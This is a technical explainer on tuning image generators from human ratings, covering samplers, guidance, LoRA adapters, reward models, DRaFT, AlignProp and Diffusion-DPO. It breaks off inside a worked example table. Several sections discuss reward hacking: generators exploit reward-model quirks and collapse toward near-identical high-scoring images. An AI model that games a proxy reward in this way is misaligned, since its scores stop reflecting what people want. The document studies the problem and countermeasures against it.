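# Preference tuning of text-to-image models from human ratings: methods, controls and failure modes

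## How image generators, human ratings and low-rank adapters work

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Preference tuning is a short stage of extra training that changes the model so that people like its pictures more. People called raters choose between generated images, or approve and reject them one at a time, and the training shifts the model towards the images they favoured. The model before tuning is called the base model.

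The extra stage exists because the main training has a different aim. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, describe the main stage as training on a huge, loosely curated collection of images, which teaches the model about the world with little regard for how good any one picture looks. Afterwards, developers want improvements such as nicer composition or more expressive light. Nobody can write these goals as a formula, so developers optimise a proxy reward, a substitute that they can compute.

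Companies now do this with large production models. Xu, Gao and colleagues tuned the image model Qwen-Image-2.0 (*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, 2026). Ban, Hsu and colleagues tuned two openly available models with votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare images from anonymous generators (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, 2026).

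### From noise to a picture

The dominant kind of image generator is the diffusion model, and many recent ones use a variant of it, flow matching. Both learn to undo noise. In flow matching, training takes a real image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and blends the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and has to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads straight from the image to the noise. The training error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true velocity. Older diffusion models usually predict the noise $\epsilon$ itself, which serves the same purpose. (Some papers run the clock the other way, with the clean image at $t=1$. Nothing depends on it.)

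Generation runs this process backwards. The program draws pure noise, has the network predict the velocity, moves a little way against it, and repeats until $t$ reaches 0. The simplest rule for one such move is the Euler step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_t + (t_{\text{next}} - t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the network's weights. With 40 equal steps, each lowers $t$ by 0.025. The early steps, where noise is high, determine the layout and content, and the later steps add detail.

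In practice the network works on a compressed version of the picture. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) used public code to reconstruct the procedure for FLUX.1, a 2024 model family from Black Forest Labs. Two text encoders turn the prompt into lists of numbers. The program draws noise on a grid one eighth as wide and high as the final picture, with 16 numbers at each point, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels begins as 262,144 random numbers. A large network then predicts the velocity at each step, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

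Three settings of this procedure matter for everything that follows, because each can change the picture while the weights stay the same.

The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. A deterministic sampler adds no further randomness, so the same model, prompt, settings and seed give the same image again. Researchers can therefore compare models fairly by giving them the same seeds. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with tuned versions of it on 398 prompts, using the same 32 seeds per prompt for every model. With different seeds, a few lucky draws for a tuned model could be mistaken for an effect of training.

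With more steps, the program follows the path from noise to image more closely. Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, but quality soon levels off. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced a deterministic sampler, DDIM, and measured it on small photographs with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images where lower is better. The distance was 13.36 with 10 steps, 4.67 with 50 and 4.04 with 1,000. When the starting noise was the same, changing the number of steps altered the fine detail but left the main features of a picture mostly the same. Some later models need very few steps because their makers trained them to take shortcuts. FLUX.1-schnell, one of the FLUX.1 family, needs four, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026).

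The sampler is the rule for taking a step. Euler and DDIM are deterministic. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many different images unless the seed also fixes the noise added later. The choice of sampler matters most when there are few steps. In the same 2020 experiment, the stochastic sampler then in standard use scored 41.07 with 10 steps, three times as far from real images as DDIM with identical weights. Deterministic samplers are often better for ordinary generation, but some forms of reinforcement learning need a stochastic sampler because they learn from the random differences between attempts.

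### The guidance scale

A prompt on its own steers the picture rather weakly. Nearly every system therefore exaggerates its effect, with a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program drops the prompt at random from some examples, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

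$$\hat v = v_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{uncond}})$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the sampler uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged. Above 1 the sampler goes past that prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 4.5 gives 0.2 + 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.55. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$, so a paper in their notation reports the same setting as 3.5.

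The overshoot improves individual pictures and makes them follow the prompt more closely. It also makes the images for one prompt more alike, and generation takes longer because the network runs twice per step. Bhatnagar tried four scales from 1 to 7 on the base model and chose 7 for the main comparisons, though 4.5 gave almost the same results. Ban and colleagues generated their FLUX.2-dev test images at 4.0. A higher scale can raise preference scores without any training, so comparisons have to control the scale.

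FLUX.1-dev, on which hobbyists and researchers have trained many adapters, is an exception to the formula. Black Forest Labs distilled guidance into it from the larger FLUX.1-pro, training the smaller model to produce the guided result directly. It takes the guidance scale as an input and, as *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) points out, makes no separate prediction without the prompt. Setting the scale to 4 therefore does something different in FLUX.1-dev than in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

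### Low-rank adapters

Most of the weights in such a network sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models, keeps each original matrix $W$ frozen and adds a small trained correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is only $d \times r$ and $A$ is only $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, but it can change the layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. The adapter consists of the $B$ and $A$ pairs for all the matrices that a developer chooses to adapt.

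FLUX.1's network represents each patch of the image as a list of 3,072 numbers. A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has 9,437,184 weights. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ have 98,304 weights each, or 196,608 together, about 2% as many as the full matrix. At this rank, the scaling factor is 1 with $\alpha = 32$ and one half with $\alpha = 16$.

Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Their product is then zero, so the model starts identical to the base model, and every later difference comes from the adapter.

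The first reason to use low-rank adapters is that training them takes less memory. Common training algorithms keep running averages of the gradient for each weight they train, but not for frozen weights. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen model. With rank-4 adapters on two kinds of matrix, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. These savings explain much of the appeal to hobbyists, who can train an adapter on modest hardware and share it through sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face.

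An adapter is also easy to remove after merging, since subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights recovers the base model. Bhatnagar merged the adapters before generating so that a tuned image took exactly as much computation as an untuned one. Users can also adjust an adapter's strength after training by scaling the correction. Multiplying it by 0 gives the base model, by 1 the tuned model, and by 0.5 something in between, which can help when the tuning has gone too far.

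The convenience of adapters has influenced what researchers test. Xu and colleagues observe that researchers have tested reinforcement learning for diffusion models mainly with adapters, and that training all the weights at scale is less explored. Results from an adapter may not carry over to a model trained that way.

### What raters record

The most common rating is a choice between two images for the same prompt. The two images and a label for the preferred one form a preference pair. Raters can also compare a tuned model with another model by choosing between an image from each. The tuned model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that its image wins, which is 50% if raters like the two models equally.

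A rater can also rank several images, and a ranking of four images gives six preference pairs. Often people only pick the best image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected choices from a chat server where users picked one image out of two to four. A pick from four images gives three pairs but doesn't show how the other three images compare with each other.

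In the third kind, the rater sees one image at a time and approves or rejects it. The approval rate is the share of images approved. Bhatnagar's human checks used this method for a factual question: whether the image was correct for its prompt. Two raters agreed on 98 of the 100 images in one set. Raters have more room to disagree about questions of taste. A graded version replaces the yes or no with a score, often from 1 to 5.

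An approval rate cannot replace a win rate, or vice versa. If raters approve 80% of the images from both models, the tuned model may still win most comparisons if its acceptable images are a little prettier than the base model's. A model can also win 60% of comparisons when most of the images from both models are bad.

Researchers have not settled whether pair choices or single-image scores make better training data. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) on pair choices and another on scores from 1 to 5, then tuned an image generator against each. They report finer texture and fewer flaws with the single-image scores, and suggest that a score records how good an image is, not just whether it is better than another. However, their evidence for the difference is a set of example images, and the two groups of raters had different instructions. Ban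 and colleagues trained their reward model on about 5 million pair choices, and live voters preferred the generator tuned with it to the base model.

### From choices to a reward model

To learn from pair choices, a program needs a link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each image a score $r$ and sets the probability that image $a$ beats image $b$ to

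$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, also mention the Plackett–Luce model, a more general form for full rankings.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns such a score. Developers usually start from a network that already handles pictures and text. For each preference pair the network scores the winner and the loser, and training lowers the loss

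$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it is 1 lower, and the second case produces a larger correction to the weights. After training on many pairs, the network can score any number of images that no rater has seen, in seconds, which makes it useful for tuning.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score does not change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and scores from two reward models do not share a scale. The scores also do not show why raters disagreed. If 60% of raters prefer one image and 40% prefer the other, the best fit scores the first image 0.41 higher, whether all the raters were nearly indifferent or two groups had strong, opposite preferences. Because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, a generator under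 training can find images that score well but that people do not want, which is called reward hacking.

### Reading a rating gap as a win rate

Public leaderboards use the same Bradley–Terry model, with one strength for each generator instead of one score for each image. They then stretch the result to resemble Elo ratings, the scale that chess players know. Design Arena, a site that ranks AI systems by votes on their designs, takes 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of $\Delta$ points means a win rate of

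$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Implied win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Tuning by Xu and colleagues raised Qwen-Image-2.0 from 1115 to 1193 points. On the usual scale, that 78-point gain implies that voters would prefer the tuned model's image to the base model's about 61% of the time. The 69 points that Ban and colleagues gained on FLUX.2-dev imply about 60%. Both gains are solid, though each base model would still win roughly two comparisons in five. These percentages are inferred from ratings fitted across a whole pool of rival models, so directly comparing each tuned model with its own base could give somewhat different results.

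### Four routes from ratings to weights

Developers have four main ways to use ratings to update a model's weights, and each can store the update in an adapter. Training on labelled images continues ordinary training with images that raters or a reward model have sorted into liked and disliked. Reward-gradient training traces the reward model's score back through the sampling steps and adjusts the weights to raise it. Direct preference optimization trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so that the tuned model favours the winning images over the losing ones more strongly than the base model does. In online reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates new images, a reward model or some other test scores them, and an update makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

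## The first preference adapters: Human Preference Score and DRaFT, 2023

In 2023, when Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were the usual base models, researchers found two ways to train an adapter on human preferences. Wu and colleagues trained a network to score images by predicting people's choices, used the scores to sort existing images into good and bad, and trained an adapter on the sorted images. Later that year, a group at Google DeepMind skipped the sorting and used the gradient of such a score to update the adapter directly. Researchers no longer use either system as a whole, but they still use parts of the second.

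### Sorting images with the Human Preference Score

Wu and colleagues took their preference data from the chat history of a Discord server where people used Stable Diffusion through a bot. A user typed a prompt, the bot returned several images, and the user could send one back for refinement. Wu and colleagues treated that image as the preferred one. The dataset contained 98,807 images and 25,205 choices from 2,659 users, and nearly all the choices were among four images. Images in one set differed only in their seed, so the choices could not reflect a preference for a particular guidance scale or number of steps. However, a user might send back an image because it was a promising start, even if another one already looked better.

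Standard measures of image quality did not capture users' preferences. The Inception Score, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied a set of images is, was 16.27 for the images users chose and 16.23 for the others.

Wu and colleagues therefore built their own measure. They started from CLIP, a network that turns pictures and texts into vectors, so that a picture and its caption point in similar directions. They fine-tuned it on 20,205 of the choices, pulling the preferred image's vector towards the prompt's vector and pushing the other images' vectors away. The Human Preference Score, or HPS, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, times 100:

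$$\text{HPS}(I, c) = 100\,\cos\big(e_{\text{image}}(I),\, e_{\text{text}}(c)\big)$$

On the remaining 5,000 choices, the network picked the user's favourite 43.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for CLIP without the extra training and 26.1% for random guessing. People who tried to guess the same choices were right 42.0% of the time, so the users must have chosen largely by personal taste or for a private purpose. In a separate test, participants compared 398 pairs, each with one image from Stable Diffusion and one from OpenAI's DALL·E. The network agreed with a participant 61.5% of the time, almost as often as two participants agreed with each other (63.5%).

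### A marker for bad images

The next step was to sort images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated images with their prompts. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues took the highest-scoring image $I^*$ and computed its share of the exponentiated scores:

$$p = \frac{e^{\text{HPS}(I^*,\,c)}}{\sum_{I} e^{\text{HPS}(I,\,c)}}$$

With $n$ images for the prompt, they kept $I^*$ as a preferred image if $p$ exceeded $2/n$. For four images, $p$ had to exceed $1/2$, and a lead of 1.1 points was enough if the other three images had equal scores. Prompts with only two images could never pass, since $p$ would have had to exceed 1. They selected the worst images by the same rule with the signs of the scores reversed. The resulting training set had 37,572 preferred and 21,108 non-preferred images.

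A diffusion model learns to imitate its training images, so training on bad ones would normally make its output worse. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues put "Weird image." in front of the caption of every non-preferred image and left the captions of preferred images unchanged. The model could then learn to associate the marker with the faults and unmarked prompts with good images. To limit side effects, they mixed in 200,231 real images that an aesthetic predictor had rated highly. They trained a rank-32 adapter in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 steps.

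The marker becomes useful at sampling time. Classifier-free guidance normally pushes the image away from the network's prediction without a prompt. The sampler can use another text, called a negative prompt, in place of the missing one, and Wu and colleagues used "Weird image." there. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise, so the guidance formula becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{weird}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{weird}})$$

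with $s = 7.5$. If the network predicts 0.5 for one number in the grid with the prompt and 0.3 with the marker, the sampler uses 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8. At every step it moves towards the prompt and away from what the model has learned to call weird.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from DiffusionDB and generated one image per prompt with each model, using the same seed for both. Five participants chose the image that better satisfied what the prompt's writer had intended. The tuned model won the vote on 72% of the prompts and the original model on 28%. (Wu and colleagues write of images with "more than 3 votes", but since the two shares add up to 100%, they almost certainly mean at least three out of five.)

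The tuned model won the majority vote on 72% of prompts, but its share of individual votes may have been lower. If each of the five people had independently chosen it with a probability of 62%, it would have won about as many majorities. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is also about 9 percentage points either way. Still, these five people clearly preferred the tuned model. The improvement was largest where the original image had obvious faults, such as tangled limbs, and the adapter did little for images that were already good.

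How much of the improvement came from the preference data is unknown. Besides the sorted images, the tuned model trained on 200,000 attractive real ones, and it sampled with "Weird image." as a negative prompt. Wu and colleagues also trained a control adapter on only the real images for the same number of steps. In their examples, it still draws unnatural limbs that the full adapter avoids, which suggests that the sorted images mattered. But the five participants compared only the full adapter with the original model, and the study did not test the original model with the same negative prompt.

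### DRaFT: a gradient through the sampler

Sorting uses a score only to decide which pile an image goes into. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which also uses information about how to change the score. A reward model is a neural network, so a program can compute how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. DRaFT carries this gradient back through the sampler to the adapter's weights.

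Write one sampling step as $x_{t-1} = f_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, with $t$ counting down from $T = 50$ to 1, so that $x_0$ is the finished image. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s} \right) \frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor in each term measures how the output of step $t$ changes with the weights. The product carries that change through all the later steps to the finished image.

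The obstacle is memory, because computing these terms requires the activations (the intermediate results of every layer) from all 50 runs of the network. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) calculated how much memory Stable Diffusion would need. Ordinary training on one image at a time takes about 20 gigabytes, so 50 chained steps would take about 1 terabyte. Training an adapter instead of the full weights halves that to about 500 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing reduces it much further by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. This brought the total down to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single processor, but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

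Clark and colleagues also used adapters and checkpointing, but found that they could drop most terms of the sum. Their variant DRaFT-K runs all 50 steps and keeps only the terms for the last $K$. With $K = 1$, the backward pass covers a single run of the network and no longer needs checkpointing. Scores were higher than with the full sum. The table shows mean scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, a successor to HPS, after 10,000 training steps with HPSv2 as the reward.

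| Version | Mean HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, gradient through all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 steps | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.3500 |
| Last step only | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

The likely reason is the long product in the formula. If each factor magnified a change by 10%, 49 of them would magnify it about 107 times. Clark and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they exploded as $K$ grew. Clipping them to a fixed size helped the full version but did not close the gap.

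A gradient from only the last sampling step can change more than finishing touches, because every step uses the same adapter. When Clark and colleagues switched the adapter on only for the end of sampling, the images did not change substantially until it covered at least the last 10 to 20 steps. The tuning could also affect content. A model tuned on a mix of rewards nearly always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time.

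The best version in the table, DRaFT-LV, reduces the randomness of the one-step gradient. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it and computes another gradient, without generating a new image. With two repeats, training was about twice as fast as with the plain one-step version, for about 10% more computation.

### ReFL and AlignProp

ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), a forerunner of DRaFT, appeared earlier in 2023 with the reward model ImageReward. ReFL stops the sampler at a random point near the end, has the network predict the clean image directly from there, and scores that prediction. The gradient passes only through this prediction. Clark and colleagues showed that ReFL is identical to one-step DRaFT if it always stops at the last step. In their comparison, ReFL scored 0.3427, slightly below one-step DRaFT, and learned about half as fast as DRaFT-LV.

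AlignProp, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, instead backpropagates through many sampling steps. At first they used all 50, and within two epochs the model produced the same image for every prompt. To prevent this, they chose the number of steps at random, from 0 to 50, for each update. They argued that always stopping after a few steps would bias training towards late, local changes. To support this, they switched the trained adapter off for parts of the sampling run and found that it mostly shaped content in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones. Clark and colleagues had found one-step training effective, so the two groups disagreed about whether backpropagating through many steps is worth the extra computation.

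In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), Kim and Sim reran all three methods, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2. Their results neither favoured long gradients nor confirmed Clark's ranking. On the benchmark's own prompts, the base model scored 23.57 on HPS v2.1 (which multiplies scores by 100), AlignProp 24.93, DRaFT-LV 26.87 and ReFL 34.95. Each method trained for as long as its original recipe prescribed, so this is more a comparison of recipes than of ways of computing a gradient.

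### Over-optimization and the adapter's strength

Training with reward gradients is fast, but it can also quickly over-optimize the reward. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts for 45 common animals, with an aesthetic predictor as the reward. The model reached high scores more than 200 times faster than with a reinforcement-learning method of the time. The images improved at first, but the predictor did not take the prompt as input, and with further training the images collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring picture.

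Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety. They first randomly disabled up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, so that the generator could not rely on any one of them, but the images still lacked variety. They also added a bonus for differences between images in the same batch. This made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score, and it could make the images overly stylised.

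Rewards trained on human choices did subtler damage. HPSv2 pushed the model towards colourful, less photographic pictures, and a model tuned on several rewards sometimes produced rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The tuned models' scores in the table above are also probably outside the range in which they track what people like. Tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 score around 0.35, while SDXL, a larger and newer model, scored 0.277 on the same benchmark without such tuning. A few hours of training are unlikely to have made the old model so much better than SDXL. Clark and colleagues assessed their models with reward scores and sample images, so there are no human votes to confirm this.

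A second reward model provided a cross-check. One-step DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when trained on PickScore, a reward model based on votes from users of a web app. Some of the larger gain may be real improvement that PickScore does not capture, but a good part probably reflects the quirks of HPSv2.

Clark and colleagues then compared ways to limit the overfitting, training on HPSv2 and tracking PickScore. Scaling down the finished adapter's correction worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the tuned model's output close to the base model's. For their largest run, which combined three rewards, they settled on 0.75 of the adapter's full strength. One training run is enough to try every strength, whereas each setting of the KL penalty needs its own run. Adapters trained on different rewards can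 also be added together in chosen proportions to mix their styles.

This is decent evidence for adjusting the strength, but PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the same version of CLIP, so they may miss the same flaws. The KL penalty was also a weak version of the idea, because it compared the two models only at the last sampling step. Developers who have tuned all the weights, rather than a low-rank adapter, can also adjust the strength by subtracting the base weights and scaling the difference.

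### What researchers use now

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls HPS, PickScore and ImageReward "classical" reward models. Newer reward models build on large multimodal models, which handle text and images together. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) still trains against PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor.

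Direct preference optimization and online reinforcement learning are now alternatives to reward gradients, which researchers continue to adapt to new uses. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) replaces the long backward pass with a shortcut and trains adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *RankE* (2026) passes the reward gradient into the decoder of a generator that builds images from discrete codes.

Kim and Sim address the overfitting itself. They compare it to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image fools a classifier. If the reward rises steeply in some direction, the generator can gain points through changes that people barely notice or dislike. Their remedy is to move each image a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward most, and to train on the score of that worsened image:

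$$\tilde r(x) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Kim and Sim nudge the generator's weights in a similar way. An improvement that survives both changes is less likely to depend on a narrow spike in the reward. When AlignProp trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the ordinary reward, HPS v2.1 rose but PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened reward, both scores rose, and PickScore reached 21.53. In a 17-person study on two larger models, the flattened versions won between 57% and 65% of visual-quality comparisons against the same methods without flattening. Kim and Sim call that study too small for firm conclusions.

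### Does low rank limit drift?

Adapters were common in this early work. *DPOK* (2023), a reinforcement-learning method, also trained one on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An adapter can take the model far from where it started, even though it holds few weights. Its rank limits the number of independent directions in which each matrix can change but not the size of the change, so even a rank-1 correction can be arbitrarily large.

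The 2023 runs show that a low-rank adapter does not guarantee that a model will avoid collapse. AlignProp's adapter had about 800,000 trainable weights, compared with 800 million in the full network, but the model still collapsed to a single image. The small DRaFT runs that produced near-identical animals used rank 8.

*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) comes closest to testing rank directly. It tuned SANA-Sprint, a small generator that can draw a picture in one step, with reward gradients from a mix of human-preference scores. It then evaluated the model on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. GenEval was not part of the reward, so a lower score after tuning suggests that the model was losing other abilities.

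| Adapter | GenEval score, one step |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.70 |
| Rank 8 | 0.59 |
| Rank 16 | 0.65 |
| Rank 64 | 0.68 |
| Rank 128 | 0.67 |

Every adapter lowered the score, and the smallest lowered it the most, contrary to what we would expect if low rank protected the model. However, the size of the correction also depends on the factor $\alpha/r$. The rank-128 run used $\alpha = 256$, a factor of 2, and the same $\alpha$ at rank 8 would give a factor of 32. Unless $\alpha$ changed along with the rank, the small adapters trained with a much larger multiplier, which could explain some or all of the drop in score.

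Another experiment in *Noise Hypernetworks* shows the same thing without preference data, using the redness of the image as the reward. At the first learning rate tried, the model with a rank-128 adapter produced pure red images after a few training steps, so the rate had to be lowered to show a gradual effect. The paper also trained adapters that changed only the starting noise, with the generator frozen and a penalty on the size of the change. With these adapters, GenEval rose from the base model's 0.70 to 0.75 at rank 128 but stayed at 0.70 at rank 8. The low rank limited what these adapters could do, but the protection came from the penalty and the frozen generator.

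Work on rank outside preference tuning doesn't settle the matter either. In *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning*, Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues (2026) observe that the effect of rank in diffusion models is "not well characterized" under controlled conditions. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 32 on 32-by-32-pixel photographs and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. After 10 epochs, ranks 4 and 8 did best, at about 124, while the others scored between 131 and 132. In runs of 20 epochs, this advantage almost disappeared. Ranks 4 and 8 did worse than before, and ranks 4, 8 and 16 all scored between 130.9 and 132.3. The recommendation of small to moderate ranks therefore rests largely on the 10-epoch results.

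The evidence is limited, and none of these results compares an adapter with a fully fine-tuned model. A fair comparison would train the full weights and adapters of several ranks on the same reward, with the learning rate and $\alpha$ tuned for each. It would then use checkpoints with equal reward gains, because otherwise the version that learns fastest would appear to drift most. People could then judge whether the adapters had kept more of the base model's variety.

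## Diffusion-DPO: learning directly from pairs of images

In late 2023, Bram Wallace, Meihua Dang and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO, which builds its loss from ordinary denoising errors instead of using a reward model. The Human Preference Score and DRaFT both need a reward model, whose quirks can end up in the generator. Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for language models earlier that year. Most later work on tuning from stored pairs either extends Diffusion-DPO or uses it as a baseline.

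### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the usual goal of preference tuning, which is a high reward without straying far from the base model. Let $p_\theta(x_0|c)$ be the probability that the tuned model draws image $x_0$ for prompt $c$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)$ the same probability for the frozen base model. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,x_0)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

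The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over images from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different, so $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the base model.

This goal has an exact solution. Writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and merging the two terms gives

$$-\beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*\big) + \beta \log Z(c), \qquad p^*(x_0|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\, e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta}$$

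where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $p^*$ add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and $Z(c)$ does not depend on the weights, so the maximum lies at $p_\theta = p^*$. The ideal tuned model is therefore the base model with its images reweighted by reward. If one image has a reward 1 point higher than another, tuning multiplies its relative odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

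Computing $Z(c)$ would take a sum over every possible image. DPO avoids it by solving for the reward:

$$r(c,x_0) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x_0|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so the $Z(c)$ terms cancel. With the trainable model in place of $p^*$, and $w$ and $l$ for the winning and losing images, the loss for one pair is

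$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0^w|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0^l|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l|c)}\right)$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, but an image's score is how much more likely the tuned model is than the base model to generate it.

### From image probabilities to denoising errors

A language model can compute the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but a diffusion model cannot compute the probability of an image this way because it is a sum over the many denoising paths that lead to that image. Diffusion-DPO replaces the sum with a quantity that can be computed. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in full.

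The derivation first replaces the KL divergence between finished images with the KL divergence between whole paths from noise to image. The divergence between paths is never smaller, so the penalty is at least as strict. Because a path's probability is a product over steps, the log ratio becomes a sum over steps.

That sum, averaged over paths, is still inside the $-\log\sigma$ function. Because the function is convex, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the original loss, by Jensen's inequality. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the same derivation. Training can then sample one random step at a time.

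Finally, nobody knows which path the model would have taken to a stored image. The method substitutes a path made by adding noise to the image, as in ordinary training. Each denoising step is a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, so its log probability is minus a squared error, up to constants. The final loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\!-\beta\Big[\big(\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)\|^2\big) - \big(\|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l)\|^2\big)\Big]\Big)$$

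where $\beta$ has absorbed the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the base model at denoising the winner, or gets worse than it at denoising the loser. For flow-matching models, errors in the velocity replace errors in the noise, as in *ColorFLUX* (2026), which uses the loss to colour old photographs.

Each training step adds noise to both images of a pair, runs the tuned model and the base model on each noisy image, and updates the tuned model. The step doesn't generate any new images. If the tuning uses an adapter, a single copy of the network can serve as the tuned model with the adapter on and as the base model with it off.

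### One pair, worked through

The table gives invented errors for one pair of images under two possible outcomes of some training. Each error is averaged over all the numbers in the image grid, and $\beta = 2000$.

| | Base model | Tuned, outcome A | Tuned, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the winner | 0.2000 | 0.1996 | 0.2002 |
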